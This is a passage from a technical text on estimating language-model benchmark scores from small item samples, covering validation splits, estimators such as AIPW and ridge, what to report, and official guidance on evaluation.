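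On MTEB, the method picked almost the same five benchmarks with or without the held-out family. The loss must therefore come mostly from new families behaving differently, which a better choice of benchmarks would not fix. The average also covers a wide range, from 0.32 for one developer's models to 0.87 for another's. The small loss on MMLU is probably an underestimate, because the family labels come from model names, so a fine-tuned model from the held-out family stays in the fit if its name doesn't identify the family.

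### Targets stronger than every reference model

Zhang and colleagues repeated their comparison of eleven methods on 19 benchmarks, this time splitting the models by score. The lowest-scoring half served as the reference models and the top 30% as the targets. The table gives the mean absolute error in points, with the random-split result for 50 items in the last column.

| Method | k = 50 | k = 100 | k = 200 | k = 50, random split |
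|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, random items | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| AIPW, random items | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| tinyBenchmarks, gp-IRT | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Anchor Points, cluster weights | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| Items and linear weights optimized together | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Ridge, best of 10,000 random subsets | 12.8 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Ridge, random items | 13.6 | 12.1 | 11.1 | 2.9 |
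| Lasso | 16.6 | 15.3 | 14.6 | 3.6 |

An evaluator who validated on a random split would choose ridge over AIPW, and would then get more than three times the error on a much stronger target model. Adding items would help little, since going from 50 to 200 items cuts ridge's error by less than a fifth, compared with more than half for the plain average.

The ten-item table shows how this happens. Models C and D are its weaker half, and A is the strongest model. Suppose A gets items 2, 5, 7 and 9 all right. C and D both fail items 5, 7 and 9, so a ridge rule fitted to C and D gives those items no weight. With λ = 1, the rule predicts 26.7% plus 6.7 points for getting item 2 right. It therefore predicts 33% for both A and B, whose full scores are 80% and 60%. A's plain average is 100%, which is 20 points too high but much closer than the ridge prediction.

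Ridge regression shrinks its predictions towards the reference models' mean, which adds to the error when the target model is far above that mean. Item response models handle this better, probably because their ability scale has no upper limit and gp-IRT also gives weight to the observed answers.

#### Why AIPW survives

AIPW starts from the target's plain average and adds an adjustment that averages roughly zero even when it is based on poor predictions. It fits those predictions to the target's own answers, so a strong target gets high predictions even if every reference model is weak.

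AIPW helps less when its predictions are poor. With 50 items, it lowered the error by 30% in the random split but by only 13% for stronger targets, though it still beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. For a benchmark of 1,000 items, the variance formula given earlier implies correlations of about 0.74 and 0.50 between predicted and actual item scores. Weak models' results predict less accurately which items a strong model will fail.

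The gain for stronger targets shrank to 11% with 100 items and 2.3% with 200. As in the random split, the k/N term that Zhang and colleagues point to explains little of this. With N = 1,000, it would only reduce the gain from 13% to 11%. The regression may also be less stable at k = 200. It has one coefficient per reference model, roughly 40 to 220 of them in this split, and a weakly penalized regression often performs worst when it has about as many coefficients as data points. Running about 15 more random items would match the gain at k = 50, and running about ten more would match it at k = 200.

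#### Similarity matters as well as strength

Zhang and colleagues also measured how closely each target's pattern of right and wrong answers matches the reference models'. For each pair of models, the similarity is

$$\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their results were unrelated. In the ten-item table, A and B agree on 80% of items when chance would give 56%, so their similarity is 0.55. A and D agree on 40% when chance would give 32%, for a similarity of 0.12.

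Almost every method except the plain average had larger errors on targets that were less similar to the reference models. On ImageNet, AIPW was more accurate than a plain average over twice as many items, but it was less accurate for the least similar targets.

The score split is a harder test than most real releases because it leaves out the fifth of the models that fall between the two groups, which separates the targets well from the reference models. A new model that narrowly beats the best reference model is an easier case. When Zhang and colleagues drew the ImageNet reference models only from those below 80% accuracy, ridge still beat the plain average for targets with similar accuracy but failed for targets above that range.

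#### BestRand under shift

BestRand picks a typical random subset using a few probe models that take little compute to run, and it also uses the target's own average on that subset as its estimate. Ling and colleagues tested it under shifts in score range, model family and release date, and they report that it lowered the error by 21.8% on average compared with competing methods.

The probes can remove only the part of the sampling error that their own results predict. If those results explain half of the variance in how easy the items are for the targets, perfect matching would reduce the standard deviation of the shared error by 29%. If they explain a tenth, it would fall by only 5%. Probes that resemble the targets less therefore help less, but they shouldn't make the estimate much worse than one from ordinary random items. The average of 21.8% combines three different shifts, so an evaluator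 can't use it to predict the result for a target stronger than every probe.

### Models released after the reference models

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* used date splits to predict the scores of newly released models. Its method fits a general level for each model and each benchmark, then adds a correction based on two underlying factors. It works with whole benchmarks, for example using a model's score on all of GPQA-Diamond to predict its score on all of MMLU-Pro, so its errors don't directly measure the error from running 100 items from one test.

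The test covered 27 models released after DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and up to GPT-5.1, each with more than 20 known scores. For each target model, the researchers fitted the method only to models released earlier, revealed one, five or ten of the target's scores at random, and predicted the rest. The median errors were 9.20, 4.83 and 2.57 points.

These figures make the improvement look larger than it is, because the revealed scores count as predictions with zero error. A typical model in the data has 31 known scores. If ten of them are revealed, almost a third of the errors are automatically zero, and the median of all 31 errors is only about the 26th percentile of the errors on the hidden scores. The table shows the size of this effect if every target has 31 scores and the errors on hidden scores follow a bell curve.

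| Scores revealed | Reported median error | Median if predictions never improved | Implied median error on hidden scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 4.83 | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 2.57 | 4.7 | 5.2 |

The added zeros alone would explain about two-thirds of the fall from 9.20 to 2.57. The predictions do improve, but their typical error with ten scores revealed is probably about twice the reported figure. For targets with 50 known scores, the zeros matter less, and the implied error with ten revealed is about 3.5 points.

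An error of 3.5 to 5 points is still useful, and it is close to the 4.6 points the method achieved when the researchers hid a random half of each model's scores and measured the error only on those. In this setting, new models don't seem much harder to predict once several of their scores are known. Recent reference models do help, though, since predictions for the newest third of the models were better when the method learned from the middle third than from the oldest third.

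Removing every reference model whose scores correlated at 0.95 or more with the target's also made predictions worse. Removing models from the target's provider had no clear effect, although one of the two tests narrowly missed the paper's strict significance threshold (p = 0.011 against 0.01). Similar scores may therefore be a better sign than a shared provider that a reference model is close to the target.

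#### When higher scores flatter the predictions

Smola's date splits show how the choice of error measure can hide a failure. R² here compares the prediction errors with those from guessing the old models' mean. Suppose the old models average 50%, three new models score 75%, 80% and 85%, and a method predicts 80% for each. Its R² is 0.98, although it doesn't distinguish between the three models. Its R² would be zero if measured against the new models' own mean.

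The table gives results for facility location, one of his selection methods. It chooses benchmarks so that each one left out correlates strongly with at least one that was chosen. Each new model was tested on up to five of the chosen benchmarks.

| Data | Old models | New models | R² on new models | R² in random splits of the same sizes | R² against the new models' own mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
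| HELM Lite | 30 | 61 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| MTEB | 263 | 57 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Epoch AI's benchmark data, January 2025 cutoff | 119 | 158 | 0.64 | 0.41 | −0.96 |

The new models in Epoch AI's data look easier to predict than randomly chosen ones by ordinary R². This is because they score far above the old models, and a method gets a higher R² just for predicting that new models score higher in general. When R² is corrected for this, the predictions are much worse than giving every new model the new models' average score. Mean absolute error in points avoids this problem, but the evaluator should still compare it with the plain average's error on the same models.

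A single cutoff is also weak evidence about which method is better. On Epoch AI's data, facility location had an R² of 0.88 at the July 2024 cutoff, compared with 0.29 for a second method that picks the benchmarks that jointly explain the most variance. At the January 2026 cutoff, facility location had an R² of 0.44 and the second method had 0.72. Missing scores contribute to these swings. At the July 2024 cutoff, the R² is based on 65 new models for facility location but only 12 for the second method, because few new models had scores on any of the benchmarks it chose.

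### When the target is a variant of a known model

In response to the worry about frontier models, Helm and colleagues argue that most practitioners evaluate models below the frontier or check that changing a model hasn't made it worse. Zhang and colleagues argue that extrapolation is the more common case, because finding better new models is a key purpose of benchmarking. Neither paper reports how many users do each kind of evaluation, and both can be right about different users. A company comparing 50 fine-tuned versions of one open model has little reason to worry about a score split, but a random split is the wrong check for a laboratory or safety institute testing a new flagship model.

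If the target is a variant of a model in the reference set, it is fair to validate on held-out models whose near-copies remain in the set, because the target will have near-copies there too. The held-out models should be the same kind of variant as the target, since testing an estimator on chat-tuned versions of a model doesn't test it on compressed ones.

People usually test a variant to find out whether the change did any harm, and an estimator with low error can still miss this. Suppose a model scores 80% on the full benchmark and its compressed version would score 76%. A nearest-neighbour rule that matches the compressed version to the original will predict 80% for both. The error is only four points, but the rule would predict no change however badly compression had damaged the model. To detect harm, it is better to run both versions on the same random items and compare the results item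 by item. If the evaluator still wants to use an estimator, the validation set should include variants known to have become worse, and the error should be measured on the estimated change in score.

### When to fall back on the plain average

For a target unlike the reference models, the default estimate should be the plain average score on randomly chosen items. An evaluator should report a different estimate only if its method had lower error than the plain average, at the same k, on held-out models that differ from the rest in the way the target does. The evaluator should split the models by family if the target comes from a new developer, by date if it is a new release, and by score if it is expected to lead the table.

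Even after a successful test, the target's own answers can show that the estimator is out of its depth. Any of these signs is a reason to return to the plain average:

- The target scores higher on the k items than every reference model did on the same items. Comparing scores on the same items matters because an easy sample raises everyone's score.
- The target solves several items that no reference model solves, or fails several that nearly all of them solve. Zhang and colleagues' similarity measure, calculated on the k items, summarizes this in one number, though it is noisy when k is small.
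- The reference set contains no recent model and none with a similar pattern of results.
- The estimate is more than about two standard errors from the plain average. If the target gets 85 of 100 items right, the standard error is 3.6 points, so a regression estimate of 72% is too far away to blame on the draw of items.

The last check catches only large errors, so passing it does not replace the held-out test. With 50 items and a score near 60%, the standard error is about seven points, so a regression estimate could be ten points too low and still pass.

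The evaluator can fall back on the plain average only if the items are a random sample. If the evaluator picked them with Anchor Points or an adaptive test, their plain average may be biased, and the evaluator has to draw and run a new random set. Drawing the items at random from the start is safer for a target that may turn out to be unusual. If the interval is then too wide for the decision, the evaluator can run more items, or apply AIPW to the same answers if the reference results already exist.

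## What to report

Suppose a paper reports only that a new way of estimating benchmark scores had a leave-one-out error of 1.8 points with 24 models and 40 items. Even if these figures are correct, a reader can't tell from them whether the method would work on a new model, because many of the 24 models might be near-copies and the researchers might have tried dozens of methods before choosing this one.

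An evaluator can remove such doubts by recording each decision in the order of the work. Each entry in this list prevents a particular mistake:

1. The quantity estimated, either the full score or the behaviour rate. Readers may otherwise apply an interval for one fixed benchmark to all similar requests, for which it is too narrow.
2. N, k, how the evaluator drew the k items, and how many sources they come from. The plain average is unbiased only for some kinds of draw, and 40 items about four passages tell us less than 40 unrelated ones.
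3. The number of runs per item, and who or what graded the answers. Ten answers to each of 40 items can otherwise pass for 400 items.
4. M and the number of distinct families. If the target comes from a new developer, 24 models from six families may be worth little more than six independent cases.
5. Every estimator, item set and setting tried, including those the evaluator abandoned. The lowest of many validation errors is partly luck.
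6. What the evaluator fixed before seeing any results, including exclusions and pass marks. An evaluator who picks the pass mark afterwards can put it just below the model's score.
7. The validation split, and which steps the evaluator repeated inside it. An error measured on relatives of the reference models can otherwise pass for an error on new families.
8. The errors of both baselines (the reference models' mean and the plain average) on the same held-out models and with the same k. A small error is no achievement if all the models have similar scores.
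9. The method behind each interval. Some formulas give a perfect score an interval of zero width.
10. The spread of the errors and the worst cases, as well as the mean. A mean error of five points can hide an error of 15 on the strongest model.
11. Every model's score on every item, with refusals and unusable answers marked. Others can then recompute the intervals, compare two models item by item or test another estimator.

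Baygin and colleagues make the same point about the split, writing that it isn't enough to say a study used ten-fold cross-validation. Readers also need to know which units the researchers treated as independent and how they chose the procedure.

### Graders, unusable answers and pass marks

If an AI model graded the answers, the evaluator should also report how many answers people graded. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that significance tests run directly on an AI judge's scores give too many false positives. For many numerical measures of agreement, the risk is highest when the judge and the human graders agree almost perfectly, probably because a small, consistent bias in the judge stands out more when there is little noise. The paper's remedy, prediction-powered inference, uses the answers that people also graded to estimate the judge's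 bias and correct for it, much as AIPW corrects a plain average.

Refusals and unreadable answers can change a score by several points. If a model gets 30 of 40 items right and refuses four, its score is 75% if refusals count as wrong and 83% if the evaluator drops them. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), which covers testing models that screen papers for systematic reviews, therefore recommends counting such answers and stating the rule for scoring them.

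Evaluators can easily forget to set minimum scores before they see the results. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for deciding whether to deploy language models in high-stakes fields, requires a minimum score for each quality to be set in advance. The researchers disclose that they didn't do this in their own trial, and that a minimum of 0.80 on every quality would have failed their system on two of them. The disclosure doesn't replace a minimum set in advance, but it keeps readers from assuming there was one. The trial also shows why runs and items need separate entries, because the judge scored 18 reports 15 times each, which gives 270 scores for a configuration but only 18 items.

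### The one-line report in full

The table expands the one-line report from the start of this section. All figures in this example, including those in the table, are invented.

| Entry | One-line version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity estimated | not stated | full score |
| Items | 40 | 40 of 1,200, drawn at random, one run each, graded by exact match |
| Reference models | 24 | 24 from 6 families, four in each |
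| Estimators tried | not stated | 60 |
| Fixed before the results | not stated | random seed, list of estimators, pass mark of 60% |
| Leave-one-out error | 1.8 points | 1.8 points for the best of 60; 2.4 with the choice made inside the loop |
| Family-held-out error | not stated | 5.4 points, with the choice made inside the loop |
| Plain average, same models | not stated | 5.9 points |
| Mean of reference models | not stated | 12.3 points |
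| Result for the target | 66% | 66% from the estimator; 27 of 40 right, or 67.5%, with a Wilson interval of 52% to 80% |

The first additions make clear that the estimate applies only to these 1,200 items, not to similar questions that nobody has written yet. Because the items were drawn at random, the target model's plain average on them is also a fair estimate, and a reader who distrusts the estimator can use that instead.

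A reader who learns that the researchers chose the estimator from 60 candidates will suspect that the 1.8-point error is too low. When the researchers repeat the choice each time they leave out a model, the error rises to 2.4 points, so luck in the selection had made the error look a quarter smaller than it was.

The number of families matters more. In leave-one-out validation, every model had three relatives among the other 23. When those relatives are also left out, the error rises from 2.4 to 5.4 points, although a little of the increase may come from fitting on 20 models instead of 23. Readers can still use the lower figure for a fine-tuned version of one of the 24 models, but 5.4 is the relevant figure for a model from a seventh developer.

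An error of 5.4 points is hard to judge without baselines. Using the reference mean as the estimate gives an error of 12.3 points, which shows that the models differ widely and that the target's answers are improving the estimate. But simply averaging those answers gives an error of 5.9 points, so using the reference models reduces the error by only half a point. The errors for each family, averaged over 200 random draws of 40 items, show where that reduction comes from.

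| Family left out | Average full score | Estimator's error | Plain average's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| B | 50% | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| C | 55% | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| D | 60% | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| E | 65% | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| F | 80% | 12.4 | 4.9 |

On five of the six families, the estimator has about a third less error than the plain average, but on the strongest family its error is two and a half times as large. With six families, a rough 95% interval for the average gain runs from −3.7 to 4.7 points, so the study doesn't show that the estimator is better overall. It may still be a reasonable choice for a target likely to score between 40% and 65%, but not for one expected to beat all the reference models.

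The full version also changes the decision about the target. If the errors follow a bell curve with a mean absolute error of 1.8 points, an estimate of 66% is 2.7 standard deviations above the pass mark of 60%, and the model seems to pass comfortably. If the mean absolute error is 5.4 points, the estimate is only 0.9 standard deviations above the pass mark. The Wilson interval for the plain average also includes 60%. The evaluator would have to run a little over 200 of the 1,200 items to get a plain average with a margin of six points either way.

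### What official guidance covers

Most of the list has some official support, but little of the guidance covers small sets of items. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for choosing and running benchmarks and for analysing and reporting the results. Arawjo notes that NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute ask for confidence intervals in their proposed guidelines, but he finds no advice on which methods suit small samples.

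NIST's companion report on statistical models supports the first entry in the list. Keller and colleagues ask evaluators to say which kind of accuracy they are estimating and to disclose their assumptions.

They also show why item-level results and repeated runs are worth reporting. A set of models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about small tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, scores varied more between questions but less when a model answered the same question again. An evaluator would therefore gain more from extra runs on the logic task and from extra questions on the table task, but couldn't tell this from the two averages.

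The most detailed recent guidance is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and wrote the document for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It recommends that they:

- keep a record of the settings they tried and discarded, with reasons
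- run each item several times and document how many
- use a power calculation, where possible, to set the number of items
- report standard errors or intervals
- keep complete logs, along with the model version and settings

The document also describes preregistration (writing down the evaluation plan before collecting data) as best practice. But it sets no minimum number of items and doesn't cover how to interpret results. It also excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so evaluators need another source for guidance on estimating a behaviour rate.

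Drawing on the UK AI Security Institute's protocol for getting the best performance out of a model, the network suggests splitting the items three ways. Evaluators would explore on two to five items, tune prompts and settings on 70% to 80%, and report results only on the remaining 20% to 30%. This is hard to do with few items, since a set of 40 would leave only 8 to 12 for the reported result. If a model gets five of ten right, the Wilson interval runs from 24% to 76%. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, and leaving 15 for the reported result would take 50 to 75 items in total.

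The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of each set usually matters more. An evaluator with 40 items can keep all 40 for the reported result by tuning the prompt on a different but similar test, or by not tuning it. Readers need to know which the evaluator did, because a score from a prompt tuned on the same 40 items is probably too high.

Guidance on benchmarks mostly concerns the items and the model under test. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2024) provides a checklist that is more useful for an estimator fitted to other models' results. The checklist has 32 items in eight sections and applies to any science that uses machine learning. Nineteen researchers from computer science, mathematics, the social sciences and health research agreed on it.

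Three of the checklist's requirements fit this work closely. Researchers must state exactly what they are estimating, justify that no information leaked from the test data into the fit, and say where their claims stop applying. In the invented study, an evaluator who chose the 40 items using the results of all 24 models would fail the leakage requirement. The claim would apply only to scores from 40% to 65%. Because the checklist is general, it doesn't require an evaluator to count model families or report a plain average.

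### How often papers report these things

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% used statistical tests when comparing models. Some of the other 84% may still have reported uncertainty, since a paper can give intervals without running a test.

*Typed Decision Models* (2026) also covers intervals, but only for papers about one new class of models. Of 27 papers that evaluated a model, 12 gave neither intervals nor significance tests for their main results. In at least seven, the researchers changed the design, training recipe, metric or threshold after an evaluation. In one, a series of changes to the input raised a correlation on a video-quality task from 0.576 to 0.797. Such changes may be real improvements, but a reader can't tell how much of the gain is luck without knowing how many versions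 the researchers tried and whether they tested the last one on new data.

The largest audit, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), covered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It combined leaderboards, evaluation logs and community contributions into one database and checked automatically which details were present. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, and most lacked both the temperature and the maximum answer length. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported a result, developers gave none of these settings and outside evaluators gave 16.6% of them on average.

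These checks concern settings, so they don't show how often developers report item counts or intervals in the system cards they publish with new models. The database's field for a link to a preregistered plan was also empty for every benchmark. The field is new, and it may be empty as much because nobody has had reason to fill it in as because evaluators rarely make such plans.

Missing item counts also make disagreements hard to interpret. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organizations had reported the same metric for the same model, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. They acknowledge that this threshold ignores sampling variance, which is large for small tests. If a model's chance of success varies uniformly between 0 and 1 across the items of a 30-item test, two runs with the same settings would differ by more than five points about 64% of the time.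 On a test with thousands of items, a gap that size would almost certainly mean that the organizations had used different settings.

### When the items must stay secret

Publishing the items lets others check whether the questions are sound and the grading is right. But it also lets the questions into the training data of later models, which may then score higher without being more capable. The international network suggests keeping questions, answers or both private. NIST has gone further. Its testing programme, described in ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), runs volunteers' models on hidden data in a closed environment. The programme's first three tasks all involve analysing images.

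An evaluator can keep the questions secret and still publish the results as a table of zeros and ones, like the ten-item table, with arbitrary item numbers and a code for each item's source. The table contains no question text, but anyone can use it to recompute the score, a clustered standard error or a paired comparison, and to refit the estimator.

If even that is too much to report, McNemar's test needs only four counts for each pair of models: the items both got right, both got wrong, only the first got right, and only the second got right. Readers still have to trust the questions. The evaluator can help by publishing a few unused examples written to the same instructions, or by letting an independent reviewer read the real ones.

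### When the sets are very small

Five reference models are too few for nested validation, but the evaluator can test one estimator fixed in advance and list all five errors instead of their mean and standard deviation. If all five models belong to one family, the evaluator cannot compute a family-held-out error, but can still report the leave-one-out error if they state that it applies only to other models from that family.

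With very few items, the raw count is the most useful figure. If a model passes 9 of 12 items, the exact interval runs from 43% to 95%. Arawjo's cutoff of 15 items is a cautious choice for software that must handle many kinds of data. The exact interval is still valid with fewer than 15 items if they are independent and scored right or wrong, and its width shows how little readers can conclude.

*ClinEdge* (2026) limits its claims to what a small test can support. Seven AI systems answered questions about 32 difficult patient cases, and each passed between five and eight. The researchers reported Wilson intervals and compared the best and worst systems with an exact McNemar test. These two systems differed on 11 cases (p = 0.55). The researchers therefore claim only that all seven systems fall in a low band, not that any one is better than another.

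Two of their figures need qualification. They report that no system reached 30%, which is true of these 32 cases, but the Wilson interval for a system that passed eight extends to 42%. They also report an overall pass rate of 21%, with an interval of 16.2% to 26.8% that assumes all 224 answers are independent. Seven systems answered the same 32 cases, so if cases that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the others, the interval for the pass rate on similar cases should be wider. A table of results by case would let readers calculate how much wider.
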